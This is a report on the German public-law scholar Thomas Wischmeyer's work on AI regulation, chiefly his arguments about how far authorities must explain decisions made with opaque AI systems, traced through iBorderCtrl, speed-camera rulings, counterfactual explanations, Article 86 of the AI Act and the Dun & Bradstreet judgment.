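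According to Wischmeyer, three journals reviewed his habilitation book. Hans Peter Bull, who became West Germany's first federal data protection commissioner in 1978, reviewed it in *Die Öffentliche Verwaltung* in 2023. Gerrit Hornung, a specialist in IT law, reviewed it in *Deutsches Verwaltungsblatt* in 2024, and Matthias Wiemers in *Gewerbearchiv*, a journal of trade law, in 2025. The book thus reached general public lawyers as well as specialists. Wischmeyer reviewed the second edition of a handbook on IT security law that Hornung had edited with Martin Schallbruch.

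### AI in the publications of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Wischmeyer brought his two technical subjects together in "Generative AI and Cybersecurity", a chapter for an Oxford handbook. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code. Attackers can use it to write convincing fraudulent emails, while defenders can use it to look for flaws in their own software. Attackers can also target the AI system itself, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will read. The EU's AI Act therefore requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models. Wischmeyer had given two talks on AI and cybersecurity in 2021, before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known.

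Wischmeyer's second AI chapter of 2025, which runs to 40 pages, examines AI regulation as a means of protecting the environment. Data centres need large amounts of electricity and water, but lawmakers designed the AI Act mainly to protect safety and fundamental rights, and its environmental rules are modest. Developers of general-purpose models must document their energy consumption, for instance, and companies can adopt voluntary codes on sustainability. The Data Ethics Commission had named sustainability among its principles, but a media law professor from Stuttgart complained to the Science Media Center that it had treated the subject only in the most abstract terms.

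With Karl Mauer, Wischmeyer also wrote a seven-page report on facial recognition in Germany for the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*. The AI Act generally bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. A member state that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, which in Germany would have to meet strict constitutional standards. In a 2018 decision on automatic number plate scanners, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the police interfere with drivers' rights even when a scan finds no match. The same reasoning suggests that a facial recognition camera interferes with the rights of everyone who walks past it.

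AI still accounts for a small share of his output. In October 2025 Wischmeyer listed 54 research articles, including several still in press. Six have AI or intelligent systems in the title: one from 2018, three from 2020 and two from 2025. Between 2021 and 2024 he published no such articles, but wrote about elections, minority governments and state secrecy. None of his five monographs is mainly about AI.

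Titles are only a rough measure, however. The six do not include a 2019 chapter on predictive policing (the use of software to forecast crimes), and the report on facial recognition appears among his smaller articles. He also announced an expanded edition of his handbook chapter on government and administration through AI.

For 2026 he listed two articles. One is on communication, for a volume marking 75 years of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other is on how knowledge about the future arises and how people come to qualify it, which also matters for his research on computer simulations at the Weizenbaum Institute. Neither article has AI in its title. He was also preparing a commentary on the statute governing the federal office for information security.

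## How far authorities must explain decisions made with AI

German authorities must normally give reasons for their decisions. This is difficult when officials rely on software whose output even its developers cannot fully explain. Three of Wischmeyer's articles on AI deal largely with this problem. He wants authorities and courts to examine such systems thoroughly, but he rejects an individual right to a full explanation of every decision.

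### Why authorities must give reasons

The German Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for a decision. If a town refuses to let a café owner put tables on the pavement, it has to tell her why, for example that the tables would leave too little room for wheelchairs, and which provision requires that room.

Wischmeyer explains the duty by its effects. An official who must write down her grounds has to weigh the arguments, which makes the decision more rational. She also has to show how the decision follows from the statute, so she cannot simply replace parliament's choice with her own. The reasons also let the café owner judge whether it is worth contesting the refusal. She can measure the pavement herself and, if there is enough room, go to court, where the judges will examine the same reasons.

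Some AI systems make this harder because they are opaque, meaning that even experts cannot reconstruct how they produced a particular output. A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote, but a neural network adjusts a huge number of numerical values to fit examples, and few of these values correspond to anything a person would recognize as a reason.

AI systems are only partly opaque, however. Wischmeyer stresses that engineers understand the systems' methods and design and can measure precisely how well they perform. But when a system makes an obvious mistake, the engineers may be unable to say where in that calculation it went wrong.

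### The 2018 article on the right to explanation

Many scholars and politicians wanted to address opacity with a right to explanation, which would entitle people to learn why an automated system reached a particular decision about them. The computer scientist Bryce Goodman and the statistician Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would effectively create one. The wording left room for dispute, because Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but only a non-binding recital mentions an explanation of the decision itself.

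In *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme* (Wischmeyer, 2018), he argued that an individual right to explanation, as its supporters conceived it, was neither feasible nor desirable. People can almost never fully explain human decisions either. He proposed organizational structures and procedures that would let competent authorities and courts review machine decisions effectively.

Suppose software selects 5,000 tax returns for closer inspection. A taxpayer who receives an explanation can check her own case, but she cannot find out whether the software selects people with foreign names more often. An authority with access to all the returns can find this out, but the taxpayer then depends on that authority, which may lack the staff or the will to look.

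Wischmeyer developed the comparison with human decisions in his English-language chapter on transparency in the 2020 volume he co-edited. He argued that transparency rules for AI are easier to design than many people assume, because lawyers have long dealt with human decision-makers, who are also partly opaque. Lawyers already have instruments for this, such as duties to give reasons and rights to see files. The state can also choose less opaque technology. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia, for instance, built their crime-forecasting system with decision trees, which are easier to follow than neural networks.

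### iBorderCtrl, a lie detector at the border

On 5 March 2020, Wischmeyer gave a lecture in Hamburg on AI and the duty to state reasons. It appeared as "Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur" ("Artificial Intelligence and a New Architecture of Reasons") in *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (Eifert, 2020). Wischmeyer's main example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system for checking travellers from outside the EU. Authorities in several member states tested it.

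An animated figure on a screen asks travellers questions while a camera films their answers. AI software then analyses their facial expressions and statements for patterns that supposedly indicate deception. The developers did not intend the software to turn anyone away by itself. Wischmeyer nevertheless sees no sharp line between software that advises and software that decides, because people tend to follow automated advice.

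He imagines a statute that allows border officers to refuse entry to travellers who try to deceive them. If the software flags a woman's answers as deceptive and an officer refuses her entry, the officer has to write the statement of reasons.

An official does not have to describe everything that caused her decision. German lawyers distinguish between how an official reaches a decision and how she presents it. She need not mention that she was in a bad mood that morning, as long as she can show that the conditions in the statute are met. Wischmeyer thinks people in the debate often overlook this point because they confuse legal reasons with a scientific explanation of causes.

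The distinction does not solve the problem in the border case. The statute requires a deception, and the finding of deception comes from the software. Because the software's result is unexplained, the officer can write that the woman tried to deceive her but cannot say which answer or expression showed it, which leaves a gap in the legal reasons.

The authority can still tell the woman that it used AI, name the factors that typically matter, describe the system's design or provide data for a full audit. Wischmeyer asks whether this is enough if the individual decision remains unexplained. The constitutional right to a hearing in court and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions suggest that it is not.

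He answers by considering how officers decide without the software. An officer who thinks that a traveller is lying can often say little more than that the traveller seemed nervous, and she may lie about her own motives. If she tends to turn away people of a certain origin, this usually comes to light only when someone compares many of her cases. Testers look for bias in software in the same way.

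Wischmeyer sees a difference between the officer and the software. A judge can question the officer, and people can in principle understand how other people think, but they cannot yet understand AI in this way. Still, he expects the difference to be one of degree in practice. He therefore describes the full explanation of each case as a "regulative idea", an ideal that guides practice, more than as a strict rule that officials have ever met.

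The comparison works well for hunches, which officers cannot put into words either, but it leaves out scale. A prejudiced officer affects the travellers at her own counter, while a faulty program can affect travellers at every crossing that uses it. This makes a review of the whole system more urgent, and iBorderCtrl might well fail one. Wischmeyer was unsure whether stable patterns of deception exist, and thought any that do probably differ between cultures.

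### The instruments of a "new architecture of reasons"

Wischmeyer wants the law to make AI systems easier to understand, even if it cannot make every decision traceable. Several of his proposals also appear in the Data Ethics Commission's opinion. His chapter in Eifert's volume names these instruments:

- labels that show whether and how far an authority uses an algorithmic system
- duties to inform the people affected, and rights to request information
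- general information for the public, for example through documentation or apps
- freedom-of-information rights and access to files
- regular reports to authorities, which the German law on airline passenger data already requires
- expert supervisory authorities and specially trained courts
- more precise statutes, particularly where the procedure remains obscure
- incentives to develop AI that is easier to explain

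He concedes that, with current technology, these measures only give people better information about how reliable a system is in general. The woman at the border still doesn't learn why the software flagged her. Whether she has to accept this depends on how strictly the constitution requires the state to make individual decisions traceable. A German court considered a similar question in 2019, in a dispute over a speeding fine.

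### The Saarland speed-camera judgment

In June 2016, a laser device in the town of Friedrichsthal recorded a driver at 27 km/h over the limit, and the authority fined him €100. The device, a Traffistar S 350, calculates a car's speed from many laser pulses and does not keep the raw data, so the driver's expert could not check the result. Two courts upheld the fine because Germany's national metrology institute had tested and approved this type of device.

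The Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, a state constitutional court, overturned their decisions in *Lv 7/17* (2019). Its judges did not doubt that the institute had worked carefully. The institute had made 21,121 measurements with the device at its test sites. But such tests take place years before the disputed measurement and cannot rule out every later disturbance, such as unusual weather or interference from new car technology.

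In the court's view, the right to a fair trial allows a defendant to look for errors even if he has no concrete sign of one. The judges argued by analogy that nobody would let the police destroy a DNA sample straight after analysing it on the grounds that such analyses are usually correct. They also relied on a 2009 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court required that citizens be able to check the results of voting computers. They held that the state cannot simply assure citizens that everything is in order.

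The lawyer Jan Mysegades defended the judgment in *Rechtsstaat sticht Software* (Verfassungsblog, 2019). He argued that if the state uses software to prove guilt, the court, the authority, the accused and interested citizens must all be able to understand how the software reached its result in the individual case.

Wischmeyer objects that the court turned a regulative idea into a rule too quickly. He praises the voting-computer judgment as far-sighted but thinks elections are too special to provide a standard for all public administration. He prefers a comparison with the general categories that lawmakers use for mass decisions. German tax law, for example, gives commuters a flat allowance per kilometre, whether they drive or cycle, and the tax office does not investigate what each of them spent. A cyclist with low costs gains, while a driver with an expensive car may lose.

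Courts accept such generalizations within limits. Parliament must authorize them and has less freedom to do so where fundamental rights are particularly at stake, so they are more acceptable in social law than in criminal law. Wischmeyer would similarly let parliament decide when a general test of an AI system is enough and when an authority must account for the individual result. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because general categories reduce what an authority must investigate, whereas opaque software affects the reasons the authority can give. He also admits that clear standards are still missing.

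For each system, Wischmeyer would examine how severely the lack of an explanation affects people's rights, how the system benefits individuals and the public, and how far his instruments can make up for the missing explanation. He could accept an administration without intelligent video surveillance. But he would see it as capitulating to the technology if authorities gave up AI altogether and left it to companies.

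The judgment may be less hostile to AI than Wischmeyer suggests. He treats missing data and an opaque algorithm as essentially the same problem, but the remedies differ. Earlier versions of the Traffistar software had stored some of the data, and the experts agreed that storage was technically possible. One of them told the court that he could check a measurement from the full data without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm. The Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes thus required an independent check of the result and did not ask for every step of the calculation. An AI system could pass this test if the authority kept the input and an expert could verify the answer by other means. An expert can verify a car's speed this way, but there may be no other means of checking whether someone lied.

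### The Federal Constitutional Court's order of 2023

The Saarland judges pointed out that their decision bound only courts in their own state, and drivers elsewhere often failed with the same argument. The appeal court in Cologne, for example, held that the judgment applied only in Saarland, according to a decision of North Rhine-Westphalia's constitutional court (VerfGH NRW, 2025).

On 20 June 2023, in *2 BvR 1167/20* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) declined to accept for decision a complaint by a driver whom a court in Lower Saxony had fined €105. A Leivtec XV3 device, which did not store the measurement data, had measured him driving 22 km/h too fast. The BVerfG considered the complaint inadmissible because the driver had not sufficiently shown how the conviction violated his right to a fair trial. A day later, in the parallel order *2 BvR 1090/21* (2023), it also declined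 to accept a complaint about the Traffistar device.

VerfGH NRW (2023) soon cited the first order when it rejected another driver's application. She had not shown that the right to a fair trial obliges the state to keep or create potential evidence for the defence. This makes it hard for drivers elsewhere to rely on the Saarland judgment. But an inadmissible complaint is a weak basis for a general rule on technology, and neither case concerned AI.

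The arguments put to the BVerfG are more useful for judging Wischmeyer's position. The Federal Prosecutor General came close to his view, arguing that the constitution requires only an appropriate level of documentation and that parliament should choose how to improve it. The driver's lawyer replied that later tests had revealed errors in the Leivtec device, even though the metrology institute had approved it. Testers had found the errors only with great effort, and experts believed that raw data would have exposed them earlier. On this account, individual checks also help to control the system as a whole, so the state cannot easily replace them with system-wide controls.

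Wischmeyer wrote two case notes on the dispute. The first, written with Oskar Schumacher and published in *Recht Digital* in 2020, covers an order of the Hamm appeal court on unstored measurement data. The second, published in *Juristische Schulung* in 2024, covers the federal order.

### Software that writes legal reasons

A statement of reasons must also address the law. In the café case, the town may have to explain what "enough room" means in a narrow medieval street. Wischmeyer sees no objection in principle to software writing this part. The law requires a defensible argument, regardless of its author's moral status. He compares AI to a weak official who has not understood the law and copies suitable passages from similar decisions. This is not ideal, but the result can still count as a statement of reasons.

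In 2020 Wischmeyer thought the technology was adequate for trivial cases at most. That assessment is now out of date, because language models can construct detailed legal arguments. His other objection applies however capable the models are. In difficult cases, whoever interprets an open legal term makes a choice that the statute does not settle. If software makes this choice, the state has in effect delegated a decision to the system or its designers. In his view, more transparency would not help, because the question is who has the authority to decide.

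### Explanations that leave the black box closed

Supporters of individual explanations can answer the objection that they are demanding the impossible. In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed "counterfactual explanations", which tell a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year and would have granted it at £45,000. The bank can find this out by changing the input and observing the output, without examining how the system works internally.

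They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. If the applicant actually earns £46,000, she knows what to correct. At the border, a counterfactual explanation might show that the officer would have let the woman in if she had blinked less. This would hardly explain why she was judged to be lying, but she could use it to challenge the decision in court.

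Wachter and her colleagues acknowledged that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to detect discrimination. An authority would still have to examine many cases, as Wischmeyer demands. The two approaches therefore complement each other, and his criticism applies mainly to supporters who expect a complete account of how the system reached its decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and the judgment in C-203/22

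Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives individuals a right to an explanation when an authority or company bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

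Under the 2024 text, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk and impose duties on their providers and users. Article 86 depends on this classification but is not among the rules to be postponed, so a postponement would make its practical effect uncertain until those rules apply.

The Court of Justice reached a similar result under the GDPR on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation,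 which tells her how different data would have changed the result, might suffice. If the agency invokes trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides what she may see.

The comparison with Wischmeyer's position is this report's own, since no title in his publication list of October 2025 mentions Article 86 or this judgment. Article 86 and the judgment both contradict his claim that an individual right to explanation is undesirable, and the judgment also weakens his claim that it is not feasible. The law has changed considerably since 2014, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the credit agency Schufa to keep its scoring formula secret and explain very little.

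But neither the EU's lawmakers nor its judges required the complete reconstruction that he considered impossible. The "main elements" in Article 86 resemble the main grounds that German authorities must already state. The rule on trade secrets relies on authorities and courts, as he had proposed. Most of the AI Act consists of duties and supervision that do not depend on individual complaints.

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes lie detectors that authorities use in border control. If an officer turned a woman away because of a system like iBorderCtrl, she could therefore ask under Article 86 what part the software had played. The answer would help her if the officer had also found a forged hotel booking, but if the software's result was the only ground, the officer could tell her little more than that, and the gap in the reasons that Wischmeyer described in 2020 would remain.
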